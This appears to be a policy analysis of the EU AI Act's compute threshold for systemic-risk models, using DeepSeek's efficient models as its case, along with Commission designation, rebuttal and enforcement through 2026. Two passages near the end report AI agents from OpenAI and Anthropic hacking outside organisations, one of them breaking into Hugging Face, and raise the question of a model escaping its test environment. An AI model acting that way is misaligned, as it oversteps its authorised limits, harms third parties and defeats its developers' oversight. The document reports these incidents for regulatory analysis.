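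If the line were raised to 10^26 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be about a thirtieth of it, and Erben and colleagues wouldn't regard the model's falling below the line as an error. They expect capabilities that first appear in very large models to become available with less compute later, and want regulators to deal with this by other means before considering a lower line. They see no need for the compute test to be perfect, because the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the line.

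This position has two weaknesses. The first is that Article 51 covers models that *match* the most advanced ones, including those that reach that level later. A line that catches only the first models to reach it therefore catches only some of the models the article covers.

The second is that 10^26 may be too high even for finding the frontier. It would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026, although Anthropic is a leading developer. The proposal would also need regular updates, because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and would offset a tenfold increase in the line after 17 to 20 months.

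### How fast the compute requirement falls

To lower the line sensibly, the Commission would need to know how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Nobody has a precise figure for the largest models. Erben and colleagues explain that measuring it would mean training very large models just for comparison, which is too expensive for researchers. They suggest that the authorities fund targeted experiments instead. They also judge that efficiency was improving more slowly in 2025 than training compute was growing, which implies a rough upper limit of four- to fivefold a year.

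Comparing two models from different companies can give absurd estimates of how fast efficiency improves. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it with less than a tenth of the compute. If that were the general rate of progress, efficiency would improve about 350-fold a year. The comparison mostly shows how much better DeepSeek's methods were than Meta's.

Comparing two DeepSeek models is fairer. V4-Flash, released in April 2026, took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Before post-training, it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. V3.2 was built on V3, so its total training compute is at least V3's 3.3×10^24 FLOP. This implies that DeepSeek's training efficiency improved at least 1.3-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4, or about 1.2-fold a year. The true rate is probably higher, because V4-Flash did better than V3.2 and V3.2's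 total also includes the training done after V3.

The range from 1.2 to 4.5 is too wide to set a legal threshold. The table shows where the line would have to be to keep catching what 10^25 FLOP could achieve in December 2023, when the EU's lawmakers agreed on the Act:

| Yearly efficiency gain | December 2024 (FLOP) | December 2025 (FLOP) | December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 8.3×10^24 | 6.9×10^24 | 5.8×10^24 |
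| 3-fold | 3.3×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 3.7×10^23 |
| 4.5-fold | 2.2×10^24 | 4.9×10^23 | 1.1×10^23 |

The middle row, which uses an assumed rate, happens to reach V3's compute in the month DeepSeek released the model. A threefold efficiency gain in one year would therefore be enough to make V3 equivalent to a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023. On that assumption, V3 was less exceptional than the reaction to it suggested, though still unusually efficient compared with Llama.

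If the line fell 4.5-fold a year, it would now be almost down to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose, and nearly every general-purpose model would be in the upper class. Even the line in the middle row would include Google's PaLM from 2022, which is no longer considered advanced. Erben and colleagues note that a falling line might need an extra condition on training date to keep old models out.

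Lowering the line wouldn't reliably catch efficient models either. A line at 3.2×10^24 FLOP would barely include V3, and it would also include Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are weaker than V3. V4-Flash is much stronger than V3, but its pre-training compute would still fall below that line.

### Whether DeepSeek-V3 was an exception

V3 proves that a developer can train a leading model, or something close to one, with a third of the line's compute. It can't show how often this happens. People also picked V3 as their example because it was surprising, which makes it a poor sample of models below the line. Other models with known compute are a better guide:

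| Model | Compute as a multiple of the line | How it compared with leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 0.79 | Below GPT-4o on three of six tests, above it on the other three |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.33 | Level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behind o1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 0.35 | Level with o1 in mathematics, behind in factual recall |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 0.25 before post-training | Level with GPT-5.2 in reasoning, behind in knowledge |
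| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | About 1 | Three to eight months behind |

V4-Flash is the most informative case after R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, it reasons about as well as Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. It has to generate much more text to do so, and it trails the larger V4-Pro on the hardest agent tasks. Ansari argues that longer reasoning during use is one reason training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. He still considers compute thresholds useful as a first screen, but not enough to regulate with on their own.

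All the strong models in the table come from DeepSeek, so the evidence could reflect one unusually skilled company. Results for open models in general suggest otherwise, although many of their developers don't publish compute figures. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. That gap is eight points on Epoch's scale, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

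Companies with little compute have three main ways to keep up, according to Epoch AI. They can improve their algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models, for instance by training on text those models generate. The last two work only after someone else has reached the frontier, which may be why such companies tend to follow closely and rarely lead.

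Developers can train models below the line that come within months of the frontier, as DeepSeek has done repeatedly. Whether the line misses advanced models depends mostly on how far behind a model can be and still "match" the most advanced ones. If four months behind is close enough, the line will keep missing models that the Act covers. If a model must equal the best models in every area, none of the models in the table qualifies, and even R1 falls short on factual recall.

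## How the Commission can reclassify a single model, and what it has done

The European Commission can override the compute test for a single model in either direction. A provider can rebut the presumption that a model above the 10^25 FLOP line is among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as having systemic risk. In both cases, the Commission has to decide how close a model must be to the most advanced ones to "match" them.

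### How a provider rebuts the presumption

A provider submits its arguments with its notification. Under Article 52, it has to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission accepts in principle that a provider can do this by showing either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it presents no systemic risk despite having them. The second is much harder to show, because the Commission disregards existing and planned safety measures, and its Guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

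To show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, a provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, parameter count, training data, training techniques, context length and expected use of tools. It decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a provider with a close case will probably lose. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the line, so a provider presumably needs better evidence for a model at 4×10^25 FLOP than for one at 1.1×10^25.

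Before it rejects the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this, and the provider has to meet all the duties for systemic risk in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the provider's information was misleading or seriously incomplete. It can also designate the same model later.

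Article 52 handles aging models poorly. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a leading model's provider would fail if it challenged the classification then. The article gives that provider no explicit right to challenge it again once newer models have overtaken its own. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII have a right to ask for reassessment.

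### A rebuttal for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta is in a better position than most providers because Llama 3.1 405B is an older model with a compliance deadline of August 2027. If Meta notifies the Commission shortly before then, the Commission will compare a model from July 2024 with models up to three years newer.

Meta would have strong benchmark evidence even today, because Llama 3.1 405B trails the best models on science questions and hacking tasks by far more than differences in test conditions could explain.

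The hacking result is more useful to Meta because it concerns a specific danger. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence among the risks of the most advanced models, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Meta would make a better case with test results in each of these areas than with general knowledge scores alone.

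Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is evidence against Meta because it is still large in 2026. Anthropic's upper limit on the training compute of most Claude models it released this year is only 2.6 times as much. The Commission could mistake Llama 3.1 405B for a current model if it judged by compute alone, so Meta would have to rely on the benchmarks.

The Commission might also object that further training could greatly improve the model at little cost, as reinforcement learning did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. NVIDIA has already made a reasoning model from a cut-down version of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta should therefore test its model with tools and after modern post-training, as well as in its 2024 form. The rebuttal would probably still succeed, because NVIDIA's version dates from 2025 and developers have released much stronger models since. Meta would have to notify the Commission again if it later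 released a much more capable version built on the same weights.

### How designation works

The Commission can designate a model in two situations. If the provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and the provider may also have to pay a fine. If the model is below the line and the provider had nothing to notify, the Commission has to rely on the criteria in Annex XIII, and the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

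The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria without weighting them, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. One criterion is whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which is presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act.

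The Commission can designate a model only if either its capabilities or its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. It could therefore try to designate a popular model that is somewhat behind the frontier. But it would risk losing in court if it relied on user numbers alone, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to the European Commission's text of Article 52. The release of much stronger models would plausibly be such a reason. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

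### Designating DeepSeek-V3 or R1

Since the Guidelines treat DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, a single designation could cover both.

| Annex XIII criterion | Evidence on V3 and R1 | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active | Supports it |
| Quality or size of the training data | 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training | Supports it |
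| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Less than half the line, even with R1's later training | Weakens it |
| Types of input and output | Text | Little effect |
| Benchmarks, autonomy and access to tools | V3 level with GPT-4o at release; R1 level with o1 in mathematics | Strong support in early 2025, weak now |
| Registered business users in the EU | DeepSeek would have to supply the number | Strong support if at least 10,000 |
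| Registered end-users | DeepSeek would have to supply the number | Supports it if the number is large |

The first two criteria put V3 close to Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters and used slightly more data. Annex XIII refers simply to the number of parameters, which most naturally means the total. V3's mixture-of-experts design therefore lowers its compute count without lowering its parameter count. But size and data, like compute, are only inputs to training, and the Commission would need direct evidence of what the model can do.

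The AI Office could get that evidence without DeepSeek's help, because anyone can download the model. It would need to choose its tests in advance, as CAISI did for V4-Pro, and run them on the leading models under the same conditions. Scores in hacking and other dangerous skills would be more useful than further results in mathematics.

Only DeepSeek can supply a reliable count of registered users, and the Commission can now demand it. That count could still understate the reach of an open model like V3, because people who download it or use it through another company's service don't have to register with DeepSeek. The Commission could add download figures and data from the companies that host the model, but neither would show how many separate businesses use it.

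The timing makes designating V3 or R1 almost pointless. The evidence for designation was strongest in January 2025, when R1 had nearly caught up with o1, but the Commission's power to designate models only began to apply in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. DeepSeek also has until August 2027 to comply, so a designation today would create no enforceable duties for another eight months, and DeepSeek could ask for reassessment before then.

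V4-Flash is a better candidate for reclassification. DeepSeek released it in April 2026 and trained it in a separate run, so it has no grace period. Its training compute is far below the 10^25 FLOP line, but its reasoning is close to the frontier. The Commission would have to decide whether the model's weaknesses in factual knowledge and hard agent tasks outweigh its strength in reasoning, and would need current user numbers.

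The Commission could also settle the status of V4-Pro, whose compute is almost exactly at the line, by designating it under Annex XIII. It could do this whether the model is above or below 10^25 FLOP, so it wouldn't have to decide whether to count the compute used for attention or for training specialist models. But the duties would then apply only from the date of the decision. If the Commission instead proved that V4-Pro had crossed the line and that DeepSeek hadn't notified it, the duties would apply from when the model crossed, and DeepSeek could be fined.

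### The Commission's response to DeepSeek

In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described two developments to Out-Law. DeepSeek had succeeded with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and a large number of models were probably above it, which is a reason to raise it. Regnier also said that the threshold should change over time, that benchmarks should supplement it, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities.

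Regnier was mostly repeating the law. His sentence about adjusting and supplementing the threshold closely follows Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces. He did not commit the Commission to a new number, a date or a decision about DeepSeek. Out-Law still thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, whether or not it met the threshold.

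The Commission's Joint Research Centre was already collecting advice on the question from a pool of outside experts, which it ran from September 2024 to June 2025 (European Commission, 2025). In October 2025 the Commission published six of their reports, including the study by Erben and colleagues and another that proposes a framework for deciding which models are general-purpose. The experts' work also informed the July 2025 Guidelines, which explained how to apply the 10^25 line but couldn't change it.

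Later that month, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief EU governments on 18 September about its plans for the threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and also wanted a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already contains one. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the whole law, but the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects, normally within three months.

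The internal note of February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, but the top item, according to LexisNexis, was an act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines and safeguards for providers. It was unclear whether the Commission could still adopt the postponed systemic-risk criteria in 2026. In April the Commission still hadn't promised a new threshold, and Bertuzzi pointed out that the existing one reflected the technology of 2023.

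### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to its announcement, the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, so it is very unlikely to have issued any alerts before that summer. The AI Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and opened reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. The announcement did not mention any designation.

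The European Commission says its AI Office received information from providers in the first year and held technical talks with them about how they assess and reduce risks. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice. The talks mainly concerned companies that already accepted that they had models in the upper class, and the Commission hasn't said whether any of the talks covered a model below the line.

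The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that all recipients got questions about the general duties, and that providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have had a list, perhaps partly provisional, of which providers had such models.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test environment before release. It has little to do with compute, since nobody seriously disputes that both companies make some of the most advanced models.

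As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a new threshold, a successful rebuttal or a designation under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that the Commission may adapt. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, but the Digital Services Act regulates online services with many users and doesn't classify the models behind them.

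Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. No such list seems to be public. This makes rebuttals especially hard to follow, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish a decision that accepts one. Without a full list, outsiders can't check whether a model known to be above the line is missing from it, so they can't tell whether the Commission has accepted any provider's arguments, or whether any provider has made them.

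### Whether designation makes up for what the line misses

Lawmakers intended designation to cover models that the compute test misses. Recital 111 presents individual decisions as a complement to the threshold, and the European Commission describes them as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks without meeting it. On this view, DeepSeek-V3 is a reason to use designation rather than change the threshold.

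Designation is also more practical than lowering the line, which would catch weaker models along with V3. A designation affects only one model, and the provider can later ask the Commission to end it. Few models with known compute are both far below the line and close to the frontier, so the Commission might need to make only a handful of decisions a year.

But a designation usually comes too late for the provider to assess and reduce risks before release, because the Commission can rarely judge the capabilities of a model below the line until its release. Under the compute test, a provider that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission before training, so it can do this work in time. If the Commission had designated V4-Flash in October 2026, DeepSeek would have had to start assessing systemic risks six months after people began to download the model, and no safety measure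 could have recalled their copies.

A designation of V4-Flash could still help because it could cover later versions built from the same pre-training run, as R1 was built from V3's. DeepSeek would then have to assess the risks of those versions before releasing them. This benefit ends when DeepSeek starts a new pre-training run.

The AI Office also has few people to watch the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July. By October its AI safety unit had about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The largest American developers are likely to take up much of the office's time.

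Members of the European Parliament have criticised the Commission as too passive. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Both were reacting to incidents at leading companies, so their criticism is only indirect evidence about designation. But if the Commission is slow to learn about companies that have to report to it, it will probably find it even harder to follow providers that don't have to.

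The Commission may have legitimate reasons for not having designated any model. It may have decided that DeepSeek's models, being several months behind the frontier, don't match the most advanced models. It may also prefer to persuade providers informally, using the possibility of designation as pressure. But it has published no assessment of a model below the line, and no evidence that the provider of such a model has changed its practices.

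Designation therefore answers the complaint that the law cannot reach a model like V4-Flash, but the Commission has had this power for 16 months and is not known to have used it. DeepSeek has released a new generation of models in that time. A published decision would help even if the Commission declined to designate the model, because other developers would learn how close to the frontier a model has to be to qualify for designation.
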